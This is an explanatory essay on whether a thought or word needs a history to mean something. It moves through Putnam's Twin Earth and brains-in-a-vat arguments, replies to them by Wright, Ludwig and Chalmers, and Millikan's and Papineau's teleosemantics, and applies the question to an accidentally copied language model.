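# Swampman, brains in vats, and whether meaning requires a history

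## What it would mean for meaning to depend on the past

Philosophers of mind and language ask what makes a thought or word about one thing rather than another. Some hold that a thought or word means something only because it has the right history, such as earlier contact with the thing it is about. Others hold that the thinker's present structure is enough. The dispute developed around thought experiments from the 1970s and 1980s, and philosophers now also debate the question for language models, the programs behind chatbots.

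A trained language model is essentially a long list of numbers. Suppose a company spends months training one, and a faulty disk somewhere else fills up by accident with exactly the same list. No training or text shaped this copy. Asked for the capital of France, both models print "Paris", and under the same settings all their other answers match too. If the trained model's word "Paris" refers to the city, does the copy's? Since the two files are identical, any difference in meaning has to come from their pasts.

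Some properties do depend on the past in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* gives the example of a mosquito bite. If a surgeon made a mark on the skin that matched a real bite in every detail, it would not be a mosquito bite, because no mosquito made it. But the same encyclopedia's *Narrow Mental Content* points out that any exact duplicate of a penny has the penny's shape, wherever it is and however it came about. The dispute is over whether meaning is more like being a mosquito bite or more like having a certain shape.

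### Content, vehicle, reference and error

Content is what a state or sentence represents, and it is why the state or sentence can be true or false, accurate or inaccurate. For example, a belief can have the content that water is liquid at room temperature. The vehicle is the physical or computational item that carries the content, such as a brain state, a line of ink or a pattern of numbers inside a computer. Two people can agree on every physical detail of a vehicle and still disagree about its content. Reference is the relation between a word or state and the thing it picks out, such as the relation between the word "Paris" and the city.

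A state misrepresents when its content does not fit the facts. Every theory of content must allow for this, and simple theories often fail to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) considers the proposal that a state represents cats if and only if cats always cause it. If Joan glimpses a small fox and thinks that a cat is there, then on this proposal her state cannot mean "cat", because a fox caused it. It must mean something like "cat or small fox", so she has made no mistake. The same reasoning applies to every apparent error, so the proposal leaves no room for misrepresentation. Philosophers are drawn to history partly because a state's past might supply a standard that the state can now fail to meet.

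The same entry distinguishes why a state has any content at all from why it has one content instead of another, two questions that are easy to confuse. The accidental copy of the language model raises the first, more drastic question, since its words may mean nothing.

It also matters which kind of meaning is at issue: the content of inner states such as beliefs, the meaning of words in a shared language, or what a speaker means by using those words on an occasion. These can differ, as when a walker points at a beech and says, "That elm is dying." In English, "elm" refers to elms, whatever the walker believes about trees. But she means that the tree in front of her is dying, and her belief is about that tree too, though she is wrong about the species.

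Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, rely on this separation. They ask whether the words a model prints refer to anything, and set aside whether the model itself refers. In their example, ants crawling through sand happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a logic student named Luke texts the same sentence. Luke has said something false about Peano, since it was Gödel who proved this, but the ants have said nothing. Even if a model's words refer as Luke's do, it would not follow that the model has beliefs, since the words on a street sign refer to a street and nobody thinks the sign has beliefs.

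### Twin Earth

In *The meaning of 'meaning'*, the American philosopher Hilary Putnam (1975) persuaded many philosophers to look outside the thinker for what determines meaning. He attacked the idea that a speaker's psychological state settles the extension of the speaker's words. A word's extension is the set of things it is true of, so the extension of "rabbit" is the set of rabbits. Putnam also identified an old restriction on what may count as a psychological state: it must not presuppose the existence of anything beyond the person who is in it. Ordinary jealousy breaks this restriction, since nobody can be jealous of a rival who does not exist. Putnam called states that respect the restriction "narrow" and states like jealousy "wide".

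Putnam imagines a distant planet, Twin Earth, that is almost exactly like Earth. Some of its people even speak English. But the liquid they call "water" is a compound other than H₂O, with a formula so long that Putnam shortens it to XYZ. XYZ tastes like water, quenches thirst, falls as rain and fills the lakes. Visitors from Earth would at first assume that "water" means the same on both planets. After a chemical analysis, they would report that on Twin Earth the word means XYZ.

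Putnam then sets the case in 1750, when no chemist on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Oscar on Earth and his counterpart on Twin Earth may match in appearance, feelings, thoughts and inner monologue. Yet Oscar's word "water" is true of H₂O, and Twin Oscar's is true of XYZ. Their narrow psychological states are the same but their words have different extensions, so narrow psychological state alone does not fix a word's extension.

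The argument relies heavily on the claim that "water" already had its modern extension in 1750. Someone might object that the word then covered any clear, drinkable liquid, and that chemists narrowed it later. Putnam replies that when people introduce such a word by pointing to a glass and saying "this is water", they assume that the liquid in it is the same liquid as most of what their community calls "water". Scientists may take a long time to find out whether two samples are the same liquid. So an English speaker of 1750 who called XYZ "water" would have made a mistake that nobody could yet detect. This reply depends on what the liquid on Earth turned out to be. The *Narrow Mental Content* entry notes that if some of what people on Earth called "water" had been H₂O and some of it XYZ, the English word would have covered both.

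Other versions of the case work even when the relevant chemistry is known. Suppose pots on Twin Earth are made of molybdenum, which ordinary people cannot tell from aluminum, and the names of the two metals are swapped there. A metallurgist on either planet could easily tell the metals apart, but an ordinary speaker's word "aluminum" still refers to aluminum on Earth and molybdenum on Twin Earth. Putnam also admitted that his concept of an elm was exactly the same as his concept of a beech, yet his two words referred to different trees, as they do for everyone else. His slogan for the result was that "'meanings' just ain't in the head!" The metal and tree versions also avoid a flaw in the most famous one, where Twin Oscar could not be an exact duplicate of Oscar because the human body is mostly water and Twin Earth has no H₂O.

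Putnam's argument was about words. Colin McGinn in 1977 and Tyler Burge in 1979 extended it to thoughts, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* sets out the steps. People report a belief with a "that" clause, and the sentence in the clause expresses the belief's content. If "water is wet" means something different when Oscar says it than when Twin Oscar does, the beliefs they express with it differ in content. Beliefs with different contents are different beliefs, so Oscar believes something that his double does not.

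Burge added a case about society. A patient believes that he has arthritis in his thigh, which is false, because arthritis affects only the joints. In a second version of the case, the patient has the same body and inner life, but doctors in his community also use "arthritis" for certain ailments of the thigh. There he has a true belief about a different condition, and the only difference between the two cases is how other people use the word.

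Putnam's slogan slightly overstates the point. A sunburn is on the skin, but it is a sunburn only because the sun's radiation caused it. Likewise, a belief can be in the head even if something outside the head helps make it the belief it is. Some philosophers resist even this more careful conclusion. Tim Crane argues that Burge's patient has the same dispositions in both communities and therefore the same concept. Gabriel Segal points to concepts such as *ghost* and *phlogiston*, which people reason with although no such things exist. Surroundings cannot supply the content of those concepts in the way Putnam describes, so perhaps they do not supply the content of *water* either. But an externalist can agree that empty concepts get their content from some other source and still hold that *water* gets its content from water.

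### Three things an externalist may require

Internalism is the view that a thinker's present inner structure fixes the content of their thoughts, so exact inner duplicates share that content. Externalism is the view that such duplicates can differ in content because their surroundings or pasts differ. Internalists can accept that the world causes people to think what they think, just as radiation can cause cancer even though cancer is an internal condition. They can say that years of learning gave a brain its structure, and that a brain with the same structure by accident would have the same thoughts.

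The word "inner" is also hard to define. Gertler (2012), in *Understanding the Internalism-Externalism Debate*, argues that no way of drawing the line between inner and outer classifies the familiar theories correctly, and recommends dropping the debate for better-defined questions. Gomes and Parrott, in *On Being Internally the Same*, propose defining inner sameness by what two agents have the capacity to know rather than by their shared physical properties. These worries matter less in the cases where history matters most, because the two systems match atom for atom or number for number, and one can ask directly whether they mean the same thing.

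Externalists also disagree about which facts outside the thinker matter to meaning. Some require only the right present surroundings. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* ascribes to Jerry Fodor (1994) the view that a thinker's internal state and current setting are together enough. Others require causal contact in the past. On Mandelkern and Linzen's reading of Twin Earth, what matters is that H₂O, and not XYZ, is part of the history of the Earth word "water". The contact can be indirect. Even if Luke knows of Peano only from one false sentence, he still refers to Peano because his community's use of the name leads back to the man.

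A stricter view requires a history of selection. Hearts are for pumping blood because earlier hearts pumped blood and their owners left descendants. On this view, a state has content only if it, or the mechanism that produces it, has a function that arose in a comparable way, through evolution or perhaps through learning. A theory that requires either past contact or past selection makes content depend on history.

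Twin Earth by itself does not show whether meaning depends on a speaker's present surroundings, his own past, or his ancestors' past. Oscar has water around him and has drunk it all his life, and his ancestors survived by finding it. We can separate these factors only by changing the story. Suppose Oscar falls asleep on Earth, wakes on Twin Earth, points at a lake and says, "That is water." He may have spoken truly if his present surroundings determine what he means, but he is wrong if his past contact with water does.

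| Case | Water around it now? | Past contact with water? | Past of selection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscar on Earth | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Oscar on his first morning on Twin Earth | No | Yes | Yes |
| A brain that has spent its whole existence in a vat | No, only a computer's signals reach it | No | Depends on the telling |
| Swampman, a man's exact duplicate that lightning makes by chance, at his first moment | Yes | No | No |

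The brain in a vat bears mainly on surroundings and past contact, because the puzzle about whether it can think of water remains whether or not it has evolved ancestors. Swampman has real water around him, so someone who requires only the right surroundings can accept that he thinks about water. Someone who denies this must require something of his past. His case does not show which requirement is right, because he lacks both past contact with water and a history of selection. The same is true of the copy of a language model that arises by chance.

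### How philosophers divide

More philosophers favor externalism than internalism, but there is no consensus. In a 2009 survey of professional philosophers by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, 51.1 percent accepted or leaned towards externalism about mental content, 20 percent favored internalism, and 29 percent gave some other answer, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020 give 58.1 percent for externalism and 26.4 percent for internalism among 1,514 respondents, some of whom endorsed both.

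Support for both externalism and internalism appears to have risen since 2009 because the 2020 survey had a wider pool of respondents and counted answers differently. Among departments comparable to those surveyed in 2009, and with the old way of counting, 50.2 percent of respondents favored externalism in 2020 and 18.2 percent favored internalism, almost the same as in 2009.

None of these figures measures support for a history requirement, because a philosopher who thinks present surroundings matter but history doesn't also counts as an externalist. Another question in the 2020 PhilPapers survey, on what grounds intentionality (the property of being about something), comes closer. Of 717 respondents, 34.7 percent accepted or leaned towards a causal or teleological answer, where teleological theories are those that appeal to functions. This was the most popular option, and the next had 15.1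 percent.

### How a language model is made

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that the model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through many layers of simple calculation. Stored numbers called weights determine what each layer does to its input. The numbers that the layers compute are called activations, and they differ with every input. In the most common design, each layer also mixes in information from other tokens, so the numbers for "it" in "The student chose the class because it was easy" can come to reflect "class". The model then gives a probability for every possible next token. After "To be or not to", it might rate "be" highest. To write a longer text, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the input and runs the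 calculation again.

Training sets the weights. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token in passages from a collection of text, often trillions of words from websites, books and articles. A procedure called gradient descent measures how far each prediction fell short and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After a very large number of shifts, the model continues text well, but it does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. In post-training, developers adjust the same weights further by training the model on examples of good replies to requests, then using people's rankings of its answers to make helpful, honest and harmless ones more likely. When training ends, the developers can store the weights as a file, and any machine that runs the same program on those numbers has the same model.

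## 1981: Putnam's brains in a vat

Six years after the Twin Earth argument, Putnam returned to reference in the first chapter of *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). The chapter opens with an ant crawling over a patch of sand and leaving a track that, by chance, looks like a drawing of Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and did not mean to draw him, so Putnam denies that the track is a picture of him. (Mandelkern and Linzen's ants are a later variation on this example.) Ludwig (1992) points out in *Brains in a Vat, Subjectivity, and the Causal Theory of Reference* that the track would still not be a picture of Churchill if it exactly matched a portrait that someone had drawn on the same beach. So likeness is not enough for representation, and most written names do not resemble what they name.

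Putnam argues that a thought, like a picture, is not about anything by itself. So it isn't enough to explain the difference, as most people would, by saying that the portrait represents Churchill because the artist was thinking of him. Putnam imagines a planet without trees, where a humanoid finds a sheet of paper on which spilled paint happens to look like a tree. The humanoid now has a mental image just like a human's image of a tree, but Putnam denies that the image represents a tree. He says the same about words in a person's head. Someone who knows no Japanese could memorize a Japanese speech from the radio and repeat it silently. Even if hypnosis gave him a feeling of understanding, he would not be thinking about what the speech is about.

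Putnam thought it magical to suppose that thoughts refer to their objects on their own, because this doesn't explain how they do so. The only explanation he found credible was causal contact. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument*, the resulting causal constraint is that a term refers to an object only if the right sort of causal connection links the two.

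This claim is modest because, as Wright (1992) stresses in *On Putnam's Proof That We Are Not Brains-in-a-Vat*, it makes causal contact a necessary condition for reference in certain cases, not a sufficient one. The word "elephant" would not refer to elephants if real elephants had nothing to do with people's use of it, but reference may require much more than that. The contact can be indirect, as with Luke and Peano. Thorpe and Wright, in *Putnam's Proof Revisited*, note that people can also refer to things nobody has encountered if they can define them in terms of things somebody has.

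The constraint also does not specify when the contact must happen. Putnam says that what a representation is about depends both on how it was caused in the past and on what the thinker is disposed to do now. His ant, his humanoid and his reciter of Japanese lack both the right causes and the right dispositions, so these cases cannot show which of the two matters.

### The scenario

In the usual story, an evil scientist removes someone's brain, keeps it alive in a vat and connects its nerve endings to a computer that makes everything seem normal. In Putnam's version, all sentient beings are brains in a vat and always have been. The universe happens to contain automatic machinery that tends the brains, and there is no scientist. When a brain tries to raise its hand, the computer makes it see and feel a hand going up. The hallucination is collective, so when one brain seems to itself to speak,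 the others seem to hear it. They really communicate, although they have no mouths or ears.

Each change removes a way the brains might refer to ordinary things. If there were a scientist, they could perhaps learn the word "tree" from him, and if they had once had bodies, they might have encountered trees themselves. The changes also make the story more threatening. Wright observes that a scientist might feed a brain mostly accurate information, but that almost everything people believe about the physical world would be false in a universe containing only brains and machinery.

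The brains do have some causal contact with a vat, since it keeps them alive. But the vat contributes in the same way to every word they think, whether "tree" or "vat". Putnam requires a special connection between vats and the use of the word "vat", and the brains have none.

Putnam suggests that the brains' word "vat" might instead refer to vats "in the image" (the vats that appear in the shared hallucination), to the electronic impulses that cause experiences of vats, or to the features of the computer's program that produce those impulses. He does not choose among these, and he allows that the word may refer to nothing at all.

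### From the constraint to the conclusion

Putnam holds that the scenario breaks no physical law and fits everything anyone has experienced, yet cannot be true. He compares it to the thought "I do not exist", which is false whenever anyone thinks it. If "vat" in the brains' language refers to vats in the image, his argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that we are brains in a vat.
2. Then, by the causal constraint, our words "brain" and "vat" do not refer to brains and vats.
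3. Our sentence "We are brains in a vat" means instead that we are brains in a vat in the image.
4. In the image we are not brains in a vat, because there we have bodies and walk about.
5. So if the supposition in step 1 is true, that sentence is false when we say it.

Putnam infers that the sentence is necessarily false, but not that it is impossible for a creature to be in such a vat. On Ludwig's reading, there could be a world of brains in vats, but its inhabitants would not be what they themselves call "brains in a vat".

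Step 3 depends on the choice of referent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if the sentence is about electronic states instead, it is no longer obviously false, since the computer or the brain might be in the relevant state. Ludwig objects to the final inference because the supposition in step 1 is in English, while the sentence judged false in step 5 is in the brains' language, which he and Putnam call vat-English. A false sentence of vat-English can look exactly like a true sentence of English, so its falsity doesn't show whether we are brains in a vat.

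Wright's version avoids both difficulties. It relies on the idea that a language "disquotes", which means that its speakers can state what a word refers to by using that very word. For example, an English speaker can say that "snow" refers to snow and that "vat" refers to vats. Each thinker has to run the argument for himself:

1. My language disquotes.
2. In vat-English, the phrase "brain in a vat" does not refer to brains in vats.
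3. In my language, "brain in a vat" means something.
4. So in my language it refers to brains in vats (from 1 and 3).
5. So my language is not vat-English (from 2 and 4).
6. If I am a brain in a vat, then any language I have is vat-English.
7. So I am not a brain in a vat.

The argument doesn't depend on what the brains' words refer to, or even on whether the brains have a language. It doesn't depend on the word "vat" either. Noonan (1998), in *Reflections on Putnam, Wright and brains in vats*, gives a shorter version that uses "Snow is white".

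The word "my" is essential, however. Wright imagines that he is an envatted brain in a vault of the British Museum. A visitor who knows that Wright's language disquotes can infer that Wright speaks truly when he says "'Brain in a vat' refers to brains in a vat", but not that Wright's phrase refers to what the visitor calls brains in a vat. The argument therefore works only if it is stated in the language of the person it is about.

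### Do we know which language we speak?

Critics have mostly attacked line 4. If reference depends on causal contact, then someone who does not yet know whether he is a brain in a vat seems not to know whether he speaks English or vat-English. Anthony Brueckner, who pressed this objection in 1986, conceded that a thinker could prove the sentence "I am a brain in a vat" false in either language. But someone can know that a sentence is false without knowing what it means. Ludwig reports that Brueckner compared the thinker to someone who has learned that the sentence "Omega is not a regular cardinal" is true but has no idea what it means.

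Wright replies that people can use a word to state its reference without being able to identify the referent in any other way. People can know that "the Scarlet Pimpernel" refers to the Scarlet Pimpernel without knowing who he is. Externalism also doesn't make people more likely to be wrong about their own thoughts. If a thinker's surroundings fix what he means when he thinks "Snow is white", they also fix what he means when he thinks "I believe that snow is white", so "snow is white" must mean the same in both thoughts.

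Ludwig points out that skeptics about the external world normally grant that people know what they mean. If people did not know this, they could not follow the skeptical argument. Brueckner would have to show that, given the causal constraint, people can find out what they mean only by investigating what has caused their words. But a theory of what fixes meaning does not by itself explain how people know what they mean. The disagreement has continued in a joint book by Brueckner and Ebbs, who take opposite sides on whether the worry about knowing one's own meanings makes sense.

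Even if its premises are true, the argument may not give anyone a reason to believe its conclusion. Thorpe and Wright compare it with a puzzle due to Michael McKinsey. By the causal constraint, I can refer to water only if I or someone in my speech community's history has had contact with it. I can refer to water, so one of us has had contact with it. It seems odd that anyone could learn this historical fact without empirical investigation.

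Thorpe and Wright illustrate what may have gone wrong with a zoologist on the Amazon who has malaria and seems to see a jaguar. He thinks, "That cat really is a magnificent specimen." On some theories, nobody can have this kind of thought unless it is about a real cat. But the zoologist can't conclude from having the thought that he isn't hallucinating, because if he doubts that the cat is real, he should also doubt that he is having that kind of thought. Someone who seriously wonders whether he is a brain in a vat may likewise no longer be entitled to assume that he can refer to vats. But, as Thorpe and Wright also say, he can't worry about being in a vat if he can't refer to vats.

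The philosopher Thomas Nagel described a fear that Putnam's argument leaves in place. A thinker who cannot say "Perhaps I am a brain in a vat" can still say that perhaps he lacks the concepts needed to think the truth about what he is. Wright traces readers' dissatisfaction with the argument to this fear, and he thinks it also defeats Putnam's larger purpose. Putnam wanted to refute metaphysical realism, the view that the world is so independent of thought that even an ideal theory could be false. But his argument can rule out only predicaments that people can conceive.

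All of this concerns what thinkers can prove about their own situation. Even if the argument fails as a proof, a brain without the right contact with vats may still be unable to refer to them.

### Envatted last week

Suppose a surgeon removed a woman's brain last week and connected it to the computer so smoothly that she noticed nothing. Before that, she spent forty years among real trees and tanks, and a week is hardly long enough to change what her words refer to. If she thinks "I am a brain in a vat", she is right. Line 6 is false of her because she still speaks English in the vat, so Wright's argument would lead her to a false conclusion.

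Wright concludes that the argument has limited force against skepticism. He imagines a scientist who envats many people and then accidentally destroys himself and the rest of the material universe. Most of the victims' beliefs about the present state of the world are then false, but their words keep their old meanings. Briesen (2008), in *Skepticism, Externalism and Inference to the Best Explanation*, agrees that Putnam's strategy does not work against recent envatment, and supplements it with an appeal to the best explanation of our experience. Ludwig thinks ruling out lifelong envatment would still be a large achievement, because it would refute the view that we can know nothing beyond our own minds and necessary truths.

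Recent envatment is more useful for the question of whether meaning depends on the past. A brain that has always been in a vat could happen to match the woman's brain exactly as it is now. Both would be in the same kind of surroundings, receiving the same signals from a computer. If her word "tree" refers to trees and the other brain's does not, the difference must come from their pasts. Someone who thinks that only present structure and surroundings matter would have to say that her words changed their reference on the night of the operation, which is hard to believe. The comparison supports the view that past contact can help determine which content a state has, but it does not show that a state without a past would have no content.

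Words may also stop referring to things the speaker was once in contact with. Wright imagines someone who passes from Earth to a perfect duplicate without noticing, and supposes that after ten years or so his word "Edinburgh" refers to the duplicate city. He can then argue, in Wright's seven steps, that he has not spent the last ten years on "Twin Earth". His premises and conclusion are true, but only because his phrase "Twin Earth" now refers to Earth. The argument does nothing to calm the fear he had before the move. The same would be true for someone envatted as an adult decades ago. Putnam's brains, by contrast, have always been in the vat, so their words never had an earlier meaning. The causal constraint does not specify how long such a shift takes, and Wright's ten years are only an illustration.

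### Ludwig's case against the constraint

Although Ludwig defends the step from the causal constraint to the conclusion, he thinks Putnam's argument for the constraint fails. Putnam needs cases in which two thinkers have exactly the same inner experience but think about different things. Ludwig asks how either of them could know what he is thinking. People do not learn the contents of their thoughts by checking what caused them. If their knowledge rests on anything, it rests on how the thoughts appear to introspection. If a thought about trees and a thought about a feature of a program appear exactly alike, a thinker cannot tell by introspection which one he is having.

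If inner experience can stay the same while content changes, people do not know what they think, which Ludwig finds intolerable. If it cannot, Putnam's thought experiments are impossible as he describes them. Ludwig suspects that Putnam thought of mental images as being like physical pictures, which people can describe without saying what they depict. But Putnam identifies the humanoid's image only by saying it is like an image of a tree, and Ludwig doubts that introspection can separate an image from what it represents.

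Ludwig acknowledges that this does not refute the constraint. Causal relations might determine how thoughts appear to introspection as well as what they are about. Wright's reply to Brueckner also applies here. If a belief about one's own thought automatically shares that thought's content, one does not need an inner mark to distinguish tree-thoughts from program-thoughts. Ludwig rejects a similar defense by Burge because he thinks it makes self-knowledge too thin. The disagreement is about whether knowing what one thinks requires more than this guaranteed match in content.

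Thorpe and Wright also use a different argument for the constraint, which appeals to Twin Earth. This helps Putnam somewhat, because Ludwig criticizes only the 1981 argument. But Twin Earth does not obviously support the larger claim that a brain that has always been in a vat differs from us in nearly all its thoughts about the external world. Oscar and his double can share many ideas about a clear liquid that falls as rain, even though "water" refers to different things for them.

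Ludwig's second complaint is about the word "refer". Suppose someone thinks that the bald man in the corner is a spy, when there is nobody in the corner. He is not thinking about any actual man, but his thought still has content. Perhaps an envatted brain that thinks "There is a tree" likewise means what we mean and is wrong. Then, as people usually assume, most of its beliefs about its surroundings would be false. Putnam can reply that his humanoid fails to represent trees in general, not just some particular tree. But that reply relies on Putnam's description of the humanoid, which Ludwig disputes.

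### A machine with nothing but words

Putnam also gives an example that does not depend on introspection, based on Alan Turing's imitation game. In this game, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. Putnam asks whether doing well at it would show that a machine's words refer to things. The machine he imagines has no eyes, ears or limbs, and its program isn't designed to use them. It can talk at length about the scenery of New England, but it could not recognize an apple tree or a cow in front of it.

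People have what Putnam calls language entry rules, which take them from experiences of apples to remarks such as "I see an apple". They also have language exit rules, which take them from decisions expressed in words, such as "I am going to buy some apples", to actions other than speaking. The machine has neither, so Putnam sees no reason to regard its conversation as more than "syntactic play". If all the apples in the world disappeared, it would go on talking exactly as before. Putnam therefore denies that it refers to apples. Later writers have had to address this conclusion when discussing language models.

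The point about disappearing apples is not enough for the argument. A recently envatted woman would also go on talking about apples if they all disappeared, yet she still refers to them. The machine's lack of contact with apples might distinguish it from her, except that contact can be indirect, and the people who wrote its program had presumably encountered apples. To rule out reference through the programmers, Putnam must also claim that speakers can borrow reference only if they have more direct contact with at least some other things. Ludwig attributes a view of this kind to causal theorists, who hold that people learn many words without encountering what the words refer to, but that such learning depends on other words they have connected with things more directly.

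Unlike the machine, a brain in a vat responds to sensory signals and sends out commands to move, so it has something like entry and exit rules. But these rules connect it to a computer, not to apples or trees.

### Chalmers on the Matrix

If an envatted brain's word "tree" refers to something in the computer, then the brain is usually right when it thinks "There is a tree in front of me". Ludwig draws this consequence from Putnam's theory, though he notes that Putnam does not. Chalmers (2003), in *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He wrote the essay for the website of the film *The Matrix*, whose hero, Neo, lives in a computer simulation without knowing it. Neo believes that he has hair, though his body in the outside world is bald. Chalmers thinks Neo's belief is true, because his word "hair" refers to virtual hair, which he does have.

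Chalmers starts from a hypothesis about reality rather than from a theory of reference. The hypothesis is that physical processes consist of computation at a level below particles, that beings outside physical space and time created the physical world as a simulation, and that our minds lie outside it but interact with it. Tables would still exist if all this were true. If physicists found that electrons are made of bits, electrons would still exist, just as tables still exist now that we have quantum mechanics. According to Chalmers, anyone who accepts this hypothesis should also accept that he has always been in a matrix, and vice versa. So someone who discovered that he had always been in a matrix should conclude that tables are made of bits.

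An obvious objection is that a simulated table is not a real one. Chalmers replies that any computation detailed enough to simulate the whole of physics could turn out to underlie physics, regardless of who built the computer or why. Whether it does depends on how the computer's processes are organized and whether they are connected in the right way to someone's experiences. A computation connected to nobody is just a simulation. In *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, Chalmers still holds that most of our beliefs are true if we live in a perfect simulation.

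Putnam's own argument that a brain in a vat can have true beliefs seems inconclusive to Chalmers. The causal constraint requires a causal connection for reference but doesn't specify which connections are enough. Chemists once used the word "phlogiston" in response to real fires, but it referred to nothing. An envatted brain's word "tree" could likewise refer to nothing without violating the constraint.

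The two also disagree about whether a vat-dweller can think the truth about its situation. Chalmers grants that "brain" may work like "water" and refer to different things in different surroundings. But he thinks other words, including "friend", "action" and "computer", mean the same for duplicates wherever they are, at least when the speakers don't rely on experts to settle what the words mean. He includes "envatted", which he defines as having a mind that exchanges inputs and outputs with a computer simulation of a world. So a brain in a vat may be unable to think that it is a brain in a vat, but it can correctly think that it is envatted. He therefore considers Putnam's argument a red herring and holds that nobody can rule out being in a matrix. If he is right about these words, causal contact with a particular environment fixes only part of what people think.

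The past still matters on Chalmers's view. Someone who has lived in the ordinary world and entered a matrix yesterday may believe that he is in Las Vegas when he is in a laboratory in Tucson. His belief is false, because his past makes his thoughts refer to the real Las Vegas. Chalmers contrasts him with someone who came into existence only recently, with false memories, in an equally new matrix. That person is wrong about his past, but most of his beliefs about his present surroundings are true. So on this view a thinker can have thoughts about the world around him with almost no history, though even this one has had a little time to interact with it.

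## From 1984: the theory that selection gives states their content

Putnam made causal contact necessary for reference in many cases, but he did not say what else reference requires. The simplest addition, that a state means whatever causes it, fails because it cannot account for mistakes. Frogs catch flies by snapping at small, dark, moving things. When such a thing crosses a frog's view, the frog's visual system produces a signal that sets off its tongue. A lead pellet flicked past the frog causes the same signal, and the frog snaps at it. On the simplest theory, the signal must then mean "fly or pellet", so the frog has made no mistake in snapping at the pellet.

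Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because "fly or pellet" is two descriptions joined by "or". Joan's fox raised the same problem for her belief about cats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* credits Jerry Fodor's 1984 paper "Semantics, Wisconsin Style" with the problem's best-known form. A chapter on Fodor, *Covariance II*, adds that the simple theory also fails in the other direction, since not all cats cause people to think "cat". Likewise, a fly behind the frog causes no signal.

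One repair is to count only what causes the state in good conditions. Joan would probably not mistake a fox for a cat in daylight at close range. But a healthy frog in perfect light still snaps at pellets. And if we call conditions good only when nothing but flies causes the signal, we have assumed that the signal means "fly" instead of explaining why it does.

The American philosopher Fred Dretske had worked with a stricter relation, which he called indication. Roughly, a state indicates that a fly is present only if, in the circumstances, the state guarantees that one is. A state cannot indicate something false, so indication alone leaves no room for error either. But something can have the function of indicating and fail to do so. A fuel gauge that sticks at "full" is wrong when the tank is empty, because its function is to show how much fuel there is. The gauge gets its function from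 its designers' intentions, but nobody designed the frog. A theory that explains content by function needs functions that do not depend on anyone's thoughts.

### What a heart is for

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Doctors find the noise useful, but the heart's function is to pump, because only the pumping helped earlier animals leave descendants. An item's selected-effect function is the past effect that explains why items of its kind survived or multiplied.

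Ruth Millikan, another American philosopher, used a broad notion of this kind in her 1984 book *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories*. In the rough version she gives in *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989), an item may have a function because it is a copy of earlier items that did something useful, and it exists because they did it. Or it may get its function from the device that produced it. *Teleosemantics* (Papineau 2016) illustrates the second case with a chameleon that turns a shade of brown no chameleon has shown before. The new shade has the function of matching the branch the chameleon is on, because selection favored a mechanism that matches skin to background. Both writers also allow functions to come from learning.

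Millikan defines a heart's function by its history, although its present abilities are easier to examine. She argues that definitions based on present abilities go wrong about things that cannot do what they are for. Robert Cummins, for example, defined an item's function by what it can contribute to a larger system. By this definition, a diseased heart that cannot pump would not have pumping as its function, though pumping is what it is failing to do. The definition also seems to give clouds the function of making rain, since they do this in the water cycle, but clouds have no purpose. Defining function by what usually happens would not help, because sperm tails are for reaching an egg and hardly any sperm reach one.

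A function in this sense sets a standard that an item can fail to meet, but does not imply that anyone ought to do anything. An item can also lose its function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an emu's wings, which no longer have the function of flight, although selection once favored its ancestors' forelimbs for flying. Some philosophers therefore count only recent selection when assigning functions.

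Behavior can have a function too. In *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (1990), Millikan discusses male hoverflies, which hover in one spot and dart after passing females, but also after pebbles and distant birds. A male turns by the angle of the moving image on his retina, minus a tenth of its speed in degrees per second, plus or minus 180 degrees. If the image is 60 degrees off center and moves at 100 degrees per second, he turns 130 degrees (60 − 10 − 180 = −130). This turn puts him on course to meet a female of normal size flying at the normal speed of about eight meters per second.

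The rule "chase anything that makes an image of about this size" describes male hoverflies' behavior more accurately than "chase females" does. But only the chases that ended with a female produced more hoverflies, so catching females is the function of the chase. A male that darts after a pebble is acting as he is disposed to, but his chase fails to perform that function.

For Millikan, a rule that fits past successes counts as a purpose only if it also explains them. Suppose no female had ever crossed a male's view within a certain narrow range of speeds. A rule with an exception for images in that range would fit the successful chases as well as a rule without one, but the exception would explain none of them. Similarly, a fur-lined red coat keeps its wearer warm because of the fur, and its being red adds nothing to the explanation.

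### From past success to truth

Having a function is not enough to have content. Mann and Pain (2021) observe in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content* that the heart has the function of pumping blood, but the blood is not about anything. Millikan therefore looks for a signal that a producer makes and a consumer responds to. Evolution must have fitted the producer and consumer to each other, so that each normally depends on the other to perform its own function.

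Papineau explains the idea with the alarm calls of vervet monkeys in Kenya, which the biologists Seyfarth, Cheney and Marler described in 1980. The monkeys have separate calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. On hearing them, other monkeys run into trees, look up or look down. The truth condition of the eagle call emerges in four steps:

1. Identify the consumer and its response. The consumers are the monkeys that hear the call, and they look up.
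2. Find the benefit that explains why monkeys still respond in this way. Looking up kept earlier monkeys alive.
3. Ask what had to be the case for the response to bring that benefit. There had to be an eagle about.
4. Take this condition as the content. The call is true if there is an eagle about and false if there is not.

Papineau also states the method generally. Suppose a consumer responds to a signal R with behavior B, and its function is to achieve an end E. If C is the condition that ensures B leads to E, then R represents that C obtains.

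These steps don't depend on what makes a monkey call. Papineau supposes, for the sake of argument, that most eagle calls are responses to clouds and airplanes. Calling this readily could still benefit the monkeys, because a false alarm wastes only a glance, while a missed eagle may kill one of them. The call would mean "eagle" even if it were usually false. The disjunction problem does not arise, since clouds can cause the call without becoming part of what it means.

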